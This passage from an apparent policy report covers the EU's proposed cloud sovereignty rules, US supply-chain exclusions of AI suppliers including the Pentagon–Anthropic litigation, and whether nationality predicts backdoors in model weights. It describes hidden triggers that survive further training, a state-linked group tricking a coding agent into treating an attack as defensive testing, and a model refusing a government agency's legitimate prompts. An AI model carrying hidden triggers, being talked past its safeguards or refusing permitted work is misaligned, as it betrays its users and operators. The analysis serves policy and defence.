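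In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated, suspending new downloads in February on the advice of the Personal Information Protection Commission. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the consent or disclosure that Korean law requires. The data included the text of prompts, which went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. The commission recommended that DeepSeek have those prompts destroyed and establish a legal basis for its transfers. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and the app returned to Korean stores at the end of April.

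The German case depended on China's legal system. The GDPR allows a company to send personal data abroad only if the data keeps essentially the same protection there. Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, found that DeepSeek had not shown this, given the Chinese authorities' extensive rights to access personal data. In May she asked the company to stop the transfers, make them lawful or withdraw the app. When it did none of these, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Her report obliged the two companies to review the app but not to remove it.

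The three cases concerned DeepSeek's own app and online service, as did several governments' bans covering official devices. They do not stop a public body from downloading DeepSeek's weights and running them on its own machines, because this would not involve the transfer of data to China that troubled the regulators.

### The EU's proposed rules for public bodies

Data-protection law covers only personal data and does not address the danger that a foreign state might interrupt a service. The European Commission published its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 partly to fill these gaps. The Commission says three non-EU companies hold more than 70 percent of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022.

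The proposal would sort cloud services for public bodies into four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider itself | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |
| Customer data | In the EU unless the customer requires otherwise | Same | Same | Sensitive data in the EU, no exceptions |
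| Staff | No general rule | In the EU | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed if the provider proves that it has prevented foreign access and disruption | Not allowed, except from approved countries | Not allowed |
| Foreign software | No specific rule | Allowed, with remote interference blocked | Same | No foreign control over its development or maintenance |
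| Cybersecurity certificate | None required | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |

An American cloud company could reach level 1 through a European subsidiary, but a Chinese one probably could not. Even at level 1, a foreign-controlled provider must show that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. The text names no country, but China's 2021 rules require companies to report such flaws to the government within two days.

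Each member state would assess the risks of its public services within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after. It would identify activities that help preserve "public order", in fields such as policing, border management, justice and defence, and assign them to level 2, 3 or 4. EU institutions would do the same for their own work. All other public services would need level 1. The Commission would write the methodology and could overrule a member state that chose too low a level. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) points out that cloud providers would face considerable uncertainty until these assessments are complete.

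About 70 percent of public-sector workloads are expected to stay at level 1, the lowest level, according to *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026), written for the digital-policy group Open Future. The law firm William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* puts level 2 at around a fifth, and Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* gives the Commission's working assumption for level 4 as about 1 percent. That leaves a little under a tenth for level 3.

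A public body could ignore its required level in exceptional cases, such as if no adequate alternative exists, if a similar tender in the previous year drew no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The first exception could matter a great deal for AI, because an agency that needs a frontier model may find that only American companies offer one.

#### How a foreign country could qualify for level 3

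The Commission could approve a third country, meaning any country outside the EU, so that companies under its control could apply for level 3. The country would have to meet six conditions:

- The EU has formally found that it protects personal data adequately.
- It has no powers over the provider that conflict with EU rules on access to non-personal data.
- It cannot make the provider interrupt or degrade its service, or enforce sanctions that have no basis in EU or national law.
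- It does not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- Its cloud market is open to EU companies.
- It gives EU companies equivalent access to its public contracts.

The United States only partly meets the first condition, because the EU's 2023 decision on American data protection covers only companies that have joined a special scheme. It would have trouble with other conditions too. William Fry concludes that the CLOUD Act in practice prevents an American company acting alone from reaching level 3. The licence that the US Commerce Department demanded for Anthropic's models in June 2026 would also count against the United States under the fourth condition. Japan, Switzerland and Britain look like more plausible candidates. All three already have data-protection decisions from the EU, and the Commission discussed its options with them while preparing the proposal.

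#### Whether the rules cover a model reached through an API

The proposal's definition of a cloud service includes remote access to an AI system on someone else's servers. The law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor gives the same interpretation. An agency that uses a model through an API would therefore need a service with the right assurance level.

The definition does not cover the model itself. The assessment would cover who delivers the service and from where, but not who trained the weights or whether anything is hidden in them. A French cloud company serving Kimi K3 from its own data centre could in principle qualify for level 3, while an American company serving an American model from Paris could not.

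This boundary appears only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, so Parliament or the Council could redraw it by changing one paragraph. Level 4's ban on foreign-controlled software does not apply to hardware, but AI accelerators need software too, and Nvidia develops the software for its own chips. On a literal reading, a service that runs on Nvidia chips could not reach level 4, even with a European model.

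Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would also have to give some credit for European technology. The Commission suggests at most 15 points out of 120 for this, so a clearly better foreign system could still win.

#### Progress in Parliament and Council

The proposal is not yet law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have an equal say in the decision, according to the European Parliament's procedural summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Parliament had reached a draft report by November 2026. According to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026), the members want greater control over essential technologies and help for Europe's own technology industry.

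One dispute is whether sovereignty rules should be compulsory for private companies that run critical services. The Commission would let these companies assess their own risks voluntarily, but would keep the power to impose requirements later. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that Connect Europe, the European telecoms operators' association, welcomes the direction of Parliament's draft but warns against extending compulsory rules to private operators. In its position paper, Connect Europe (2026) supports common sovereignty criteria if they are "ambitious but proportionate".

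Most of the act would apply a year after it enters into force. An agency whose risk assessment requires a new cloud service would then have up to 12 months to move to one.

### Too strict or too weak

Opponents of the proposal disagree about what is wrong with it. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, worry about their access to the European market and consider the proposal discriminatory. At levels 3 and 4, a provider can lose a contract because of who controls it, even if it has excellent security.

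Irion makes the opposite complaint, that the act is likely to "preserve the status quo". The "public order" test excludes about 70 percent of public-sector activity from assessment for a higher level. Level 2 allows "sovereign cloud" products involving the large American companies. The exception for approved countries could also let the Commission admit a new country to level 3 after the law passes, perhaps under political pressure. Open Future wants the Commission to consult the public on such decisions and publish its reasons.

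The Commission responds to the discrimination charge by arguing that foreign control creates risks that technical security cannot remove, including espionage, sabotage and political coercion. The World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement allows restrictions that are necessary to protect public order, and the Commission argues that its rules are proportionate because most services would not need the highest levels. It rejects a purely technical solution because, it argues, the special European versions of foreign cloud services are still exposed to foreign law and disruption.

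That last argument is hard to reconcile with level 2, which would accept some of those European versions. A foreign-controlled provider at level 2 must show that it has "prevented" its home government's access to customer data. If auditors read "prevented" literally, few American companies will pass, because a contract cannot override the CLOUD Act. If they accept strong encryption and separate European staff as prevention, Open Future will be right that little changes. The Commission can write detailed rules for the audits, and those rules may matter more than the criteria themselves.

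One of the proposal's stated objectives is to raise European providers' market share by 2035. The procurement agreement prohibits public-order measures that are disguised restrictions on trade, and a rival government could cite the market-share objective as evidence that the proposal is one. The Commission tries to avoid this problem by keeping its industrial and public-order aims legally separate.

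Open Future has the stronger case by volume, because the Commission expects about nine-tenths of public workloads to stay at levels that foreign-controlled companies can reach. The discrimination charge is more convincing for the remaining tenth, which includes defence and other contracts where governments have the most reason to care who controls the provider.

### Three options for one agency

The immigration office could keep its American-hosted model, move the same model to a "sovereign" cloud in the EU, or run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers. Sovereign clouds differ in who controls them. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud opened in Germany in January 2026 with local staff and separate systems, but Amazon owns it. The French defence company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software in France.

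| Legal exposure | American hosted model | Same model, American-owned EU cloud | Same model, EU-owned cloud | Chinese weights, own servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD Act warrant | Yes | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Section 702 demand | Yes | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Order in an American lawsuit | Yes | Possible | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Transfer of personal data outside the EU | Likely by default | Removed if support and safety logs also stay in the EU | Removed on the same condition | Removed |
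| Chinese demand for data | No | No | No | Removed if nothing is sent to the developer |
| Highest plausible EU level | 1 | 2 | 3 | Not needed |

An American-owned cloud in the EU mainly solves the residency problem. It would also strengthen the office's position under the GDPR and reduce the number of people outside Europe who could read the asylum file. But the parent company might still be able to obtain the data, and an American court could order it to do so. Separate European administrators and encryption help only to the extent that they make it technically impossible for the parent to comply.

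An EU-owned cloud removes more of the exposure to American law, but only if the cloud company does too little business in the United States to fall under American jurisdiction. The American developer must also supply a copy of the model that runs without sending prompts back to the developer, and the leading developers guard their weights closely. Such an arrangement is possible, since Google offers a version of Gemini for servers disconnected from the internet.

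Safety monitoring is a likely obstacle. The European Commission suggests that, from level 2 upwards, auditors look for contracts that let the provider use data only to deliver the service, and it counts logs as customer data. A developer that wants to review suspicious prompts in California would instead have to review them in Europe or leave the review to the cloud company. Either way, it might have to argue that monitoring is part of delivering the service.

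The Chinese weights remove the most legal exposure. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek would receive the asylum file, so Chinese law and regulators' concerns about DeepSeek's app would not apply to it. The office also would not be buying a cloud service, so it would need no assurance level. The weights could still contain hidden behaviour.

These advantages last only while the office uses its own servers. If it rents accelerators from an American cloud company because it cannot afford sixty-four of them, American law reaches the data again. A maintenance contractor with remote access can create a similar problem. The proposed act would offer smaller offices another source of computing power through a public-sector cloud federation, in which public bodies could share servers with each other at cost.

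## Supply-chain security rules that exclude providers

An office that runs a Chinese model on its own servers can keep its data there, but it cannot check everything that training put into the model. Supply-chain security law is meant to address this kind of doubt by letting a government refuse a supplier for what it might do, without showing that it has done anything wrong.

### Judging a supplier by what it could do

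The argument for laws that exclude providers is that a government that waits for proof of sabotage will probably get it after the damage is done, or never, because saboteurs hide their work. Officials therefore consider whether a supplier could do harm through its product and whether a foreign state could force it to. A Chinese company's managers may be honest, but Chinese law still obliges them to help the intelligence services when asked.

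Two American statutes let officials exclude suppliers on supply-chain security grounds. Congress passed the older one in the defence authorisation act for 2011. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Congress was concerned that the globalisation of the technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The statute lets the Defense Secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power over information technology.

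Both statutes define supply-chain risk as the risk that someone "may" sabotage or interfere with a system. To exclude a supplier, an official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The official need not find that the supplier broke a law or a contract.

This standard is hard on innocent companies because a supplier can lose its business with no practical way to prove its innocence. No company can prove that it would refuse a secret order it has not yet received. The main protection against overuse is the duty to consider milder measures, which helps only if a court or Congress enforces it.

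### From phone networks to models

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE posed a direct threat to American networks. Phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. Police departments, farmers and power-grid operators likewise adopted cheap drones from the Chinese company DJI before the federal government moved to restrict new foreign-made models in December 2025.

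The chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China recount this history in the foreword to their joint report of November 2026. They see the same pattern in AI and expect it to be harder to reverse. A phone company can count its radio masts, but a software company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product. The product's buyers may not know where the model came from, as happened at first with Composer 2.

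The comparison with Huawei is weaker in other respects. The chairmen estimate that replacing a model can take months of work, compared with the years they describe for network equipment. A phone network also depends on its supplier for updates and spare parts, while a downloaded model runs without further contact with its developer. Beijing would therefore have to arrange any sabotage before the model's release, and could not target it as precisely as a software update for one country's network.

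### Country lists and tests of each supplier

A government can base an exclusion rule on a list of countries or on criteria that it applies to each supplier. A country rule might exclude every model from a developer under Chinese jurisdiction. Such a rule is easy to apply, and companies know in advance what it excludes. But it works badly for products with mixed origins, such as Composer 2, and it can treat DeepSeek's own app, which sends prompts to China, the same as DeepSeek's weights on a disconnected server.

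Under a criteria-based rule, officials examine a supplier's owners, legal duties, technical access and record. The EU's proposed cloud law takes this approach by setting conditions on foreign control, which would exclude most Chinese companies from the higher levels. The 2018 US act also requires a finding about each supplier. Such rules take longer to apply and depend on information that a supplier may be unwilling to give. They also leave more to the judgment of officials, who can apply them to suppliers that lawmakers did not foresee.

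Whether a rule excludes individual suppliers or whole countries may also matter in a trade dispute, because the public-order exception in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement covers only necessary restrictions. A government could more easily show that an exclusion was necessary if it had made a reasoned finding about that supplier. If it relied on a country list instead, it would have to argue that the country's laws expose all its companies to the same orders, which is plausible for China's intelligence law.

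### American measures, adopted and proposed

American officials and legislators discussed many measures against Chinese models in 2026, and it is easy to mistake the proposals for law.

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion under the 2011 and 2018 statutes | Law | Lets an agency exclude a supplier after a written finding |
| Entity List | In force, and includes Zhipu | Restricts exports to the company, but does not by itself forbid using its weights |
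| Sanctions for copying American models | Raised by the Treasury Secretary in July | Would punish Chinese developers |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Under discussion in the administration | Would make companies state their use on their websites |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | Possible executive order | Would make American hosts answer for harm |
| Exclusion from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Recommended by the two House committees | Would keep Chinese models out of these uses |

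Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) revealed on 20 November that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen model in its customer-service agent. Officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration.

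Disclosure would help with renamed models, since a buyer cannot assess a model without knowing what it is. But a company can disclose only what its suppliers have told it. A notice that gave only the developer's country could also mislead customers, because it would omit where the model runs and who can see their data. In response to the plan, Airbnb pointed out that it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through American service providers.

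The government has used Chinese models itself. Reuters reported in September that a federal website ran an Alibaba model to let the public search proposed regulations. Those documents are public, so leaked data was probably a minor concern. Misleading summaries or rankings of the regulations would have been more serious.

### The advisory on copied models

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the name Zhipu uses abroad. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.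 They also sent requests through resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", which hid where the requests came from. When an American company blocked one route, they switched automatically to another.

The agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is a more direct charge than one based on behavioural similarities between earlier Kimi and Claude models. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek took. They believe the Chinese government probably knew about the data extraction.

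These accusations concern past conduct, but supply-chain law does not require past wrongdoing. All six companies are accused of breaking other companies' terms of use, which is a reason to doubt their promises. The accusations are weaker evidence of danger to customers, because copying harms the American developers. Copying some of its skills from Claude does not make Kimi K3 less safe for a ministry to run.

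The advisory's three immediate recommendations are for American AI companies, not for buyers of Chinese models. The agencies want these companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information about them and subtly alter the answers they receive. If a Chinese developer unknowingly trains a model on altered answers, the model may develop faults that the developer's customers cannot trace.

### The House committees' report

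The two House committees investigated for seven months. They requested documents from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, a food delivery company, and received classified briefings. Their report of 20 November has five main findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of this use is hard to track.
- Companies choose them for their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model matches them at the price.
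- Much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on abilities extracted from American models.
- The Chinese state supports the release of open weights as a way to make other countries dependent, and developers have begun to charge for what was free.
- The risks grow as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

*House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) quotes a letter in which the committees' chairmen acknowledged that Chinese models can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more customisation.

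The House committees' recommendations fall into five groups: building an American alternative, identifying which models are running where, sharing threat information, penalising illicit copying, and setting lasting rules with allies. The committees would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

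The evidence on dependence is mixed. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that researchers at a Chinese state academy described a strategy of cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some new licences require certain large commercial customers to negotiate separate terms with the developer, and Beijing has reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models. These are good reasons to expect the next model to cost more or be unavailable. They matter less to a company content with the copy it has, because a stricter licence for a new model does not normally change the terms of an older one.

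Some of the report's most alarming examples involve attackers who use Chinese models, and excluding those models from government purchases would do little to stop them. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at about the level of Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the committees, anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In September and October, an attacker breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker could download that model regardless of what the South Korean or American government bought. These cases support the committees' call for better defences more than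 they support a ban on use.

### Whether running a model at home is enough

The Little Tech Association makes the main objection to excluding every Chinese model. In a letter reported by Woodward and Rogoyski, it distinguishes weights hosted by a domestic company from a service run by a company under an adversary's jurisdiction. On this view, a startup that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines is like a factory that uses a foreign machine tool, and the government has no more reason to interfere with the startup than with the factory.

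The committees reply that every adapted copy of a model inherits its behaviour along with its weights. John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure.

Each side is right about some of the risks. Domestic hosting addresses leaked data and withdrawn access, and the committees' argument about weights does not refute this. But the association's exceptions for foreign control, remote access and data exposure do not cover a model that writes insecure code because of its training. A model is also harder to inspect than a machine tool.

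Some companies retrain the weights as well as hosting them. Thomson Reuters told reporters at Reuters, the news agency it owns, that it had "substantially retrained" Qwen to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality, and that it runs the model entirely within its own infrastructure. Retraining can change behaviour that a company knows to look for, but the company may miss a fault that appears only under rare conditions.

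A rule that addressed both arguments would treat online services and model weights separately. A government could completely exclude online services run from an adversary's territory. For weights hosted domestically, it could require suppliers to disclose the base model and then restrict the model's use by task, because a hidden fault would matter far more in a model that writes software for a power station than in one that summarises press articles. The association's position is compatible with such limits in government and critical infrastructure.

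### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, used both supply-chain statutes against Anthropic, an American company. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it had won an agreement worth up to $200 million.

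Anthropic's terms for this work permitted uses that its ordinary terms did not, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose and attack a target without a person deciding.

In autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful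 use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing goods essential to national defence, to force the company to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th.

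The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The military would keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

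### Who controls a model after delivery

The Pentagon's written justification was a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's restrictions, its "increasingly hostile" statements to the press, and an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation.

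Anthropic answered with evidence that it gives the Pentagon a fixed copy of the model, which it cannot see into, alter or shut down afterwards. It also cannot read the military's prompts. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each version before approving it. The government did not rebut this evidence. It stopped relying on the backdoor theory and conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

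The Pentagon still had a real operational concern. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the military would need to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. A commander would have good reason to avoid a tool whose permitted uses depended on a phone call. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position.

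Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks, and it could train the next version of Claude to refuse more. This risk is harder to dismiss than the risk of a backdoor. In 2025, Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Tests before deployment should catch most refusals of this kind, although they can't cover every situation in a war.

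### Two statutes and two rulings

The two statutes send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic sued in California and Washington on the same day in March.

| | 2011 statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest term for interference | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a product's design or operation |
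| Notice to the supplier | None in the statute, though constitutional rights still apply | Required, but officials may delay it if the matter is urgent |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the only court allowed to review it |
| Ruling | Exclusion unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the 2011 statute is aimed at covert acts and hacks. She held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms, even stubbornly. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing before acting.

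The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found procedural failures. The Pentagon's records contained no discussion of milder measures. Its own rules called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

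The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into the model, these restrictions had stopped some government tasks, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation, and that giving the company a chance to respond afterwards was enough.

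The meaning of "manipulate" was central to the case. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority gave the word a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to arrange or control something skilfully. Under that definition, Anthropic's conduct mattered but its motives did not. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that the majority's definition makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

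Henderson's reading fits the rest of the sentence better. "Manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage, the malicious insertion of functions and the extraction of data, and readers would normally expect the last item to resemble the others. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that Congress, in its own statements about the law, pointed to different threats from those the majority found. In the majority's favor, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, after using "an adversary" in the earlier statute, and only one of the other verbs in the list comes with "maliciously".

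The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects the court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

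### A doctrine for foreign suppliers, applied at home

Supply-chain law allows the government to act on thin evidence about a foreign company because a hostile state could secretly give that company orders. In its case against Anthropic, the Pentagon instead described a danger from the company's own published policies. It named no hostile state, and the US government itself had legal power over the company.

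That power gave the Pentagon options it would not have against a Chinese developer. Nobody disputed that it could buy from another supplier. It could also require contractors to pass the "any lawful use" clause on to their subcontractors, so that no restricted model entered its systems through another company's product. The government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not cover cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor, but Michael's memo did not mention this problem. Lin pointed out that existing rules restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred.

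The weak procedural protections are also harder to justify when the excluded provider is domestic. Advance notice might help a foreign intelligence service cover its tracks, but a few weeks' notice would have revealed little to Anthropic, which had been exchanging draft contracts with the Pentagon for three months. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records evidence from the company that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars because of the designation. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending, giving the military's choice of AI during an active conflict priority over one company's finances.

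Other parts of the government did not treat Anthropic as a saboteur. In April, Anthropic executives and White House officials discussed working together on the Mythos model, and news reports cited in the California ruling said the NSA and NASA were starting to use it. Two months later, the Commerce Department demanded licences to keep the company's best models from foreigners. An agency can reasonably buy a product that another rejects, but these decisions are difficult to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might poison its models.

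The majority's reading also applies to far more companies than Anthropic, because every leading American developer trains its models to refuse some requests, which is "manipulation" in the neutral sense. A developer can avoid exclusion by accepting the Pentagon's terms, so the law gives officials a bargaining tool as well as a defence against sabotage. The majority would answer that a model that refuses an order in combat endangers soldiers whatever its developer's motives. That danger is a good reason not to buy the model, but a weaker reason to use a law that marks the supplier as a possible saboteur to its other customers.

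Henderson's narrower reading would do little to limit how the government deals with foreign suppliers. The 2018 act would still cover the risk of deliberate, hidden interference, and officials could still rely on a foreign state's power to order such interference without proving that the state had done so. But they could no longer use the act against a company that says openly what its model will not do.

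## Whether nationality predicts hidden flaws in a model

The 2018 act lets officials exclude a supplier because a foreign government could order the supplier to interfere with its own product. For an AI model, that is a good reason only if the provider's nationality helps predict what is in the weights.

The interference that officials fear most is a hidden trigger, also known as a backdoor or trojan. A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase, topic or situation, and then misbehaves as the saboteur intended. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the model passes them.

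The argument for distrusting a foreign model has four premises:

1. The provider's government can compel it to tamper with the model.
2. That government would have a reason to do so.
3. The tampering would survive in the weights, even if a buyer trained the model further.
4. The buyer's tests would miss it.

No state is publicly known to have planted a trigger in a released language model, so the argument depends on these premises rather than on past cases.

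### Power and motive

Besides its intelligence law, China has rules on generative AI that require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, as CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) notes. Officials who can demand these explanations can probably ask for changes to the training too.

The American government also has power over American developers. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that both producer states have the legal power and the political will to decide which countries may use their developers' models. Restricting who can use a model is much less extreme than ordering sabotage, and an American company can fight an order in court and in the press, as Anthropic did. A French or Indian buyer still has some reason to worry, because it would not know if a company complied in secret.

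States have tampered with exported security products before. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss company Crypto AG while it sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, and they rigged the machines so they could read the messages. States therefore have a motive to tamper, and customers who relied on Switzerland's neutrality were wrong about who controlled their supplier.

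China wants access to foreign networks. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), for example, warns of one group's attacks. But a state that can get in by ordinary hacking has less need to plant a hidden trigger in a model. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state attacked about thirty organisations using Anthropic's own coding agent, which it tricked into treating the work as defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski say that AI-assisted campaigns so far have exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords.

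Planting a trigger in open weights would also be risky. A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, and researchers can examine them years later with better tools. One confirmed trigger could end foreign adoption of every Chinese model, and the House Committee on Homeland Security argues that Beijing wants other countries to depend on these models for a long time. But widespread dependence would make a trigger more valuable in a war, when Beijing might no longer care about sales.

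A provider has a stronger motive to plant a hidden flaw in a model it hosts, because it could change the model for one customer and change it back afterwards, leaving outsiders little to examine.

### Whether a trigger survives further training

When a company adapts open weights, its own training may not remove whatever the developer left in them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) cites work from 2024 in which triggers survived training on good examples, training on human ratings, and training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. The last kind of training could even teach the model to hide its trigger better.

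Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, after a programme begun in 2019 by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. The programme's teams could weaken a trigger, but a defender could not be certain that the model was clean afterwards. Nobody has found a way to remove a trigger without some risk to the model's normal performance.

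Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one form of adversarial training improved backdoor removal even when the defenders did not know the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes removing unknown triggers by using internal mechanisms that different triggers share. A buyer could apply such methods as a precaution but would have trouble confirming that they had removed a trigger it never found.

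This premise is therefore fairly strong. Cursor's heavy retraining of Kimi K2.5 may have disabled any trigger in it, but nobody could rely on that without further tests.

### Four causes of a bad answer

A tester who catches a model giving a dangerous or misleading answer still has to work out the cause. There are at least four:

- **Deliberate tampering.** Somebody trained the model to misbehave under conditions that its users would not expect.
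- **Legally required censorship.** The developer trained the model to avoid or slant certain subjects because its government's rules demand it.
- **Weak safety training.** The developer did too little to stop the model from obeying malicious instructions.
- **Ordinary bias.** The model picked up a slant or a bad habit from its training data without anyone intending it.

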